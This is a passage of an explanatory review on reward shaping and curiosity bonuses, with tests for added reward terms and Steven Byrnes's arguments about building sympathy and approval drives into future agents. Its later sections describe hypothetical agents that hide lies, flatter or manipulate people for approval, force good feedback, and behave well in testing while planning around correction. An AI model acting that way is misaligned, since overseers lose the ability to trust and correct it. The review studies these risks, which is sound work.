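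The question about risk needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 100 for a crash. Driving then pays, on average, as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. A curiosity bonus that adds another 1 per kilometre changes this to once every 50 kilometres, so the car can crash twice as often before it would do better to stay parked. (Both figures are terrible, which a person would see at once.)

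The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a person prefers going at once to watching for five steps first, and prefers both to watching forever. With a bonus of 0.6, the three returns are 10, 8.4 and 6, so all three pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. With a bonus of 1.2, the returns are 10, 10.8 and 12, so all three pairs are reversed and the coefficient is −1.

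Because the calculation uses a person's ranking, it can reveal a fault in the environment reward as well as in the added term, but only if the fault affects behaviour included in the comparison. A reward such as Mirage could get a perfect coefficient if the recordings came from an ordinary policy.

### Automatic checks on rewards that language models write

Wang and colleagues had a large language model write shaping rewards as code for small grid worlds and tested automatic checks for finding mistakes. An agent trained on each reward for 500 episodes. The program then sent the results to the language model, which could revise its code up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes.

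One check warned of a possible exploit if the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. Another warned that the shaping was too weak if both the success rate and the average return were below 0.1. A third was meant to detect stalled progress, but it required more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never give a warning in these trials.

In 8 × 8 DoorKey, the language model wrote one reward function that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. An agent that makes 400 forward moves in an episode earns 8 from this bonus, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The first check is designed to detect this pattern.

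The table gives success rates with different kinds of feedback to the language model.

| Feedback | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| None, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and the automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list appears to account for much of the improvement. The further gain from the warnings was not statistically significant in either task. Wang and colleagues also gave three language models the full instructions and the list from the start, and compared the models' first attempts with their revised ones. None of the six comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Using a short trial to choose the best of three independent attempts reached 92.3% on DoorKey with the same total amount of training.

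The check for exploits also gave false alarms. When the researchers switched it off, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though each figure comes from only three runs. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and gave a warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. For a one-legged hopping robot, training longer without shaping gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the revised rewards over the same number of episodes.

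This check can give a false alarm even when the added term is potential-based. With Φ(A) = −12, an agent that has not yet found the goal collects 1.2 for every step of watching, so it has a high shaped return and no successes, although the optimal policy is still to go. The check can also miss real changes. An agent that watches once and then goes has a regret of 1 but succeeds every time. In experiments by Forbes and colleagues, agents with a plain visit bonus also succeeded every time, although they took slow routes through DoorKey.

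### Choosing a test

The table sets out what a designer needs for each test and what the result can show.

| Test | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | A small world with known rules | Any change in the optimal actions, and the regret | Changes in other environments |
| Path test | The added term and pairs of equal-length paths with the same ends | Terms that aren't potential-based | Whether the optimal policy changes in this world |
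| Planning in a frozen model | A good world model and a planner | Different plans under the two rewards | Changes hidden by model errors or by a bonus that would have shrunk |
| EPIC | Rewards for a wide range of transitions, including impossible ones | Differences that matter in some environment | Rewards in places the data don't cover; sudden jumps in regret |
| DARD | A transition model and varied data | Differences on realistic transitions | Differences hidden by model errors; small differences among similar rewards |
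| STARC | Access to the environment and a value function | Any change in the ranking of policies | Whether the change affects the optimal policy; exact zeros when estimated from samples |
| Environment score with varied weights | Many training runs | Loss of task performance, including from combinations of terms | Whether the reward or the learning caused the loss |
| Late removal of the bonus | More training after removal | A bonus that was holding the agent back | Agents that stay stuck after the bonus has gone |
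| EIPO | Two policies trained together | Conflict between curiosity and the best task policy found | Better policies that neither has found |
| Rankings by people | People's judgements of varied behaviour | Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour, including faults in the environment reward | Behaviour not included in the comparison |
| Automatic checks on training runs | A clear measure of success | High shaped return with little success | Small losses that leave the success rate unchanged |

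## Arguments about social and curiosity drives in more capable agents

Most tests of an added reward term check whether it changes the optimal policy, assuming the designer doesn't want it to. Sometimes, however, designers add a term in order to change the policy. This matters most in debates about future agents, where some researchers want to build in curiosity or something like human compassion. No one has yet built an agent with human-like social drives, so claims about how one would behave rest on argument, and experiments are relevant to only some of the premises.

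### Guidance or a further goal

A designer can add a reward term as guidance, to help the agent find the policy that is already best for the task, or as a further goal, because the environment reward leaves out something that matters. A reward for picking up the key in DoorKey is guidance, while a reward for not frightening people in the corridor is a further goal. Policy invariance prevents bad guidance from changing which policy is optimal, but it would make a further goal pointless for the same reason.

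Suppose the watch-or-go agent can spend one step helping someone who has fallen and then go to the goal. With γ = 0.9, helping lowers its environment return from 10 to 9. A plain reward of 1.5 for helping brings the total to 10.5, so the agent helps. If we add a potential-based term instead, the agent goes straight to the goal whatever potentials we choose. The helpful agent has a regret of 1, but here the regret comes from the step spent helping and doesn't indicate a fault.

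The weight of an additional goal must be chosen more carefully than the weight of potential-based guidance, which mainly affects how fast the agent learns. The agent would never help for a reward of 0.8, but for a reward of 5 it would help even if that took six steps. More training can't correct a badly chosen weight, because the weight defines what the agent is trained to do.

### The price of a preference in IncentRL

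Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, make the same distinction and work out what a further goal can cost. They train the agent on

R − β·D_KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the probability distribution over the outcomes of an action, q is the distribution the designer would prefer, and β is a weight. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match. In general it isn't potential-based, so it can change the optimal policy.

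In the simplest example, the agent acts once. One action gives no reward but produces exactly the preferred outcomes, so it has no penalty. The other gives a reward of 1 but always leads to an outcome that the designer wants only a quarter of the time, for a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39. With a penalty weight of β, the second action is worth 1 − 1.39β. It is optimal until β reaches about 0.72. Above that, the first action is optimal, and the agent gives up the whole reward.

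Wu and colleagues also bound the loss in longer tasks. A policy that is optimal for the shaped reward can lose environment reward only if it reduces its penalties by at least as much. The loss is therefore at most βc/(1 − γ), where c is the largest possible penalty for one step. This bound can be very loose. In their version of DoorKey, c is about 6.9 and β is 0.01, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is about 6.9, although the agent can earn at most 1.

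A second result guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same if, in every state, βc/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions. In the watch-or-go example that gap is 1, so the guarantee covers penalties below 0.1 per step. But if only going carries a penalty, going stays optimal until the penalty reaches 10.

When β is very large, the agent minimizes its total penalty and uses the environment reward only to choose between policies with equal penalties. Minimizing the total requires planning, because one action might have no penalty now but lead to a penalty of 1 on every later step (a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9), while another has a penalty of 1 now and none afterwards. If two actions are equally good for the task, even a tiny β makes the agent take the preferred one. A tiny β is therefore enough for a designer who wants the agent to be considerate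 only when this doesn't reduce its task reward.

Their experiment provides little evidence about preferences as such. After two million training steps on the 8 × 8 DoorKey, agents with the penalty succeeded 98% of the time and agents without it 90.5%, averaged over three runs each. The program computed the penalty from the straight-line distance to the goal, and even at the goal the penalty was 2.76. Every step therefore reduced the reward by at least 0.028, which encouraged the agent to finish quickly wherever it stood. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, and plan a comparison with a constant penalty, a plain distance penalty and a potential-based term.

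They also warn that if an agent learns p, training might reduce the penalty by making the agent's predictions resemble the preferred outcomes, without changing the real outcomes.

### Byrnes's case for designing drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that designers of future agents will face this choice of goals whether or not they think about it. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns from scratch and a small part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, that mostly doesn't. The small part supplies the reward function, in which evolution has made pain bad, eating when hungry good, and some kinds of company pleasant. Byrnes calls these rewards *innate drives* and expects that people will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way, as a model-based reinforcement learner. Its programmers would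 have to write its reward function.

He doesn't expect concern for others to appear unless that function provides for it. His example in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* is MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. The argument is convincing for an agent that learns only from reward, but an agent that has also learned to imitate people could pick up considerate behaviour that way.

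Byrnes thinks an agent probably needs curiosity to become competent, because early in training it knows too little to tell which information will be useful. Later, an agent trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprises because it has learned that this helps, so designers could perhaps switch the curiosity reward off. Curiosity may also need direction, since an agent rewarded only for finding patterns could study the shapes of clouds forever, or run a simple program that generates endless complexity, and ignore people entirely. Newborn babies seem to have an innate tendency to attend to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need something similar.

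Byrnes argues that social drives aren't necessary for competence, since people differ greatly in these drives and can be intelligent with very few of them. He mentions high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such people still have some social drives, as he says, and they grew up among others who taught them most of what they know.

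If Byrnes is right, the easiest agent to build has a curiosity drive and a reward for whatever its owner wants, such as a growing bank balance, with no concern for anyone it affects. He therefore wants more research on what reward functions should contain, because he says the field has always been more interested in how to maximize a reward. Many studies cover curiosity bonuses and shaping, but most treat the added term as guidance and test whether the agent learns faster. Work on terms meant as further goals, such as rewards for helping, is much rarer.

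### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Byrnes traces much of human kindness to two drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. *Approval Reward* makes us feel good when someone we like or admire thinks well of us. Both depend on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, so an enemy's suffering can feel good.

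In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes these drives from "behaviorist" rewards, his term for rewards that depend only on an agent's actions and the state of the world. Rewards from sympathy and approval depend partly on what the person feeling them is thinking. Someone who realizes an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels the reward then, although nothing outside has changed. A curiosity bonus also depends on the agent's internal state, because the program computes it from the agent's predictions.

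People can reward themselves by imagining approval. If your friends like baggy jeans, you may feel a little of their approval when you put on a pair alone at home. Byrnes thinks that people may do this thousands of times a day, and that we sometimes call it pride. This would explain why someone who takes pride in honesty is honest even when no one could find out.

A behaviorist reward has trouble producing that kind of honesty. If an agent receives a penalty only when people catch it lying, the penalty does not distinguish lying from getting caught. Undetected lies bring no penalty and may bring reward, so Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

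In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader objected that Approval Reward can explain why people follow norms but not why they began to enforce them, since punishing a liar wins approval only if others already see punishment as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other argues for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger at a person usually means dislike of what that person did, so you can impress someone who values honesty by getting angry at liars. He has not worked out how the brain comes to treat the sister as an enemy, and he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons he thinks track friends and enemies.

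### How the drives could go wrong

Byrnes doesn't recommend copying human drives into machines unchanged. A powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently drugged, since that would maximize pleasure. He hopes that Approval Reward would restrain the agent by making it proud to respect people's wishes, but nobody knows what balance between the two would be enough. The agent also needs a way to detect whose feelings count. It will be indifferent to some people if the detector is too narrow, and may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the detector is too broad.

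An agent that wants approval may learn to flatter, because people's reactions depend on whether it seems honest. If it cares about approval in the distant future, it has a reason to manipulate people. Byrnes has wavered on whether human decency depends on some chance of getting caught, which a very powerful agent might not face. He now thinks decent motives can survive a great imbalance of power but won't do so automatically.

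A curiosity drive could compete with human aims much as the bonus for watching competes with the goal in the watch-or-go example. If the bonus is permanent, an agent that values the distant future more will abandon its task for a smaller bonus. A fading bonus is safer in a small world, but in a large one the agent can move on to something new each time the bonus fades. It may then keep using computing power or laboratory time that people want for other purposes.

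Changing the reward later may not be enough to correct such a drive, because the agent's learned value function can keep favouring it. A mismatch between learned values and rewards is sometimes helpful. For example, many people avoid addictive drugs they would find rewarding because they have learned to see taking them as a bad plan. But if designers stop updating an agent's values too early, they preserve any values it learned by accident in training. If they continue too long, the values fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors, for example by forcing people to give good feedback.

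Today's designers usually watch what an agent does, adjust the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee that people will change it and plan around that. Such an agent could behave well during testing and pursue other aims afterwards, which would also defeat most tests of an added social or curiosity term.

### Objections from preference learning, option-seeking and culture

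Designers could have the agent infer people's wishes from their behaviour instead of writing sympathy or approval into the reward. The best-known approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains someone's choices. Byrnes considers it a useful idea in reward design but doubts that it solves the problem he worries about. The agent would first have to work out which parts of its own unlabelled world model represent a person and that person's wishes. He also isn't convinced that wanting what one person wants at the moment would make a very powerful agent safe.

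The proofs of Skalse and colleagues imply that even perfect knowledge of what people do in familiar situations is not always enough to determine what they would want in a new one. Preference learning therefore still needs assumptions about what people value, which are part of what a designer of social drives has to supply.

Another objection is that designers have less choice than Byrnes supposes. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to learn about the world and keep its options open, so any capable agent may be curious and seek power. Human ambition and the desire for status may have the same source. Byrnes agrees that agents will often seek information as a means to an end, but he doubts that this explains motives such as revenge, which people sometimes pursue even when it ruins everything else they want.

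An agent that seeks information for the sake of a task should stop once more information would not help the task enough to justify gathering it, but an agent with a permanent reward for curiosity itself may continue. Even if some curiosity is unavoidable, designers can still decide whether to reward it separately.

A third objection is that people absorb much of their social behaviour from the culture around them, without a special reward for it. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes criticizes the theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for processing rules, and proposes a cultural-evolutionary account instead. Heyes describes norms in terms of behaviour, namely complying, enforcing and commenting.

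Byrnes replies that people imitate others because they want to. Every culture includes people who know they could be cruel or dishonest, so kindness remains a choice and needs a motive. This reply doesn't establish that the motive is an innate social drive, since someone might be kind out of habit or to get something in return. The two accounts are also partly compatible. An innate drive could make approval rewarding, while culture determines what people approve of and passes on its norms through approval and disapproval.

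### Language models and the meaning of curiosity

Language models fit Byrnes's picture poorly, as he acknowledges. They first learn by predicting human-written text, so they can pick up considerate behaviour without a social reward. In *Reward Function Design*, he says his argument about lying should apply to future language models if their competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that many of the same questions already arise. Developers write down how a model should behave, and another model interprets that text to produce rewards. Such a reward is meant to change behaviour, so it is a further goal in the sense above.

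Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore without being curious. After training, a model is a fixed function from the text it has been given to probabilities for the next piece of text. Sampling more varied answers, searching through several lines of reasoning or looking up documents changes what goes into the function or how the program samples from it. The function itself stays the same. They propose four requirements for calling an agent curious, with a test for each:

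| Requirement | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Record a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task | Check that its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that saw nothing |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn | Offer actions of similar value for the task and see whether it takes the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears when its curiosity signal is removed |
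| It keeps what it has learned | Clear the text it is working from and check that its predictions stay accurate, unless its stored memory is cleared too |

A fifth requirement, for open-ended work, is that the agent choose for itself what to investigate.

By this definition, an agent studying a new material is curious if it works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. An agent that generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order is only sampling. Some developers use the term "curiosity-driven" for methods that reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this measures variety in the model's own output, not anything about the environment. They do count WorldLLM as meeting the first four requirements. It keeps a list of hypotheses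 in plain language, revises them as it observes results, and chooses actions using signals such as prediction error, without changing the language model's weights.

The main counterargument is that a language model's predictions improve as it reads more observations, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions and loses the improvement when the text leaves its context.

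This dispute is partly about what the word "curious" means. An agent that investigated skilfully within one long task and then forgot everything would fail the last test, though many people would call it curious. Byrnes expects competent agents to seek information because it helps with the task. Such an agent has no separate curiosity signal to remove, so it can't fully pass the third test. The argument is therefore more informative about how these agents are built than about how much they can discover.

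Without a curiosity term, no bonus can draw the agent away from its task, which is an advantage for reward design. Adding one would raise the usual problem of weighting it against the task reward, which Amayuelas and colleagues list as unsolved for agents that act through language and software tools.

### Which premises have been tested

Experiments support the claim that agents often need curiosity early in training, at least where rewards are rare. In the nine-room maze, agents without a bonus never found the goal. The claim that curiosity can be switched off later has less support. Performance fell when Forbes and colleagues faded out the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. But those agents couldn't reason about what they still needed to learn, so the result is a warning about timing and doesn't refute Byrnes.

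Whether a curious agent needs a separate social drive to attend to people may depend on which curiosity bonus it receives. In the virtual room of Kim, Sano and colleagues, a bonus for learning progress was enough to draw agents to the lifelike spheres, while a bonus for prediction error was not. However, that room was far simpler than a world full of clouds and computer programs, so the result may not hold there.

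There is also some evidence that a social reward can create a lasting goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents kept helping after their caregiver left if they had learned to predict the caregiver's reward. In people, watching someone's choice seems to have a lasting effect on later choices, as value shaping predicts. But Mauter and Liljeholm found that a tendency to copy explained conformity better than a reward for agreement did. Their participants were agreeing with other players in a simple game, so the result doesn't settle whether people find the approval of someone they admire rewarding.

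No experiment has tested whether an artificial Approval Reward would produce pride in honesty or only skill at appearing honest. Researchers could start with small agents, rewarding some for appearing honest and giving others a reward that depends on what they believe, then compare how they behave when dishonesty can't be detected. Even if the approach worked in small agents, a far more capable agent might behave differently, particularly if it could change the people whose approval it wanted.
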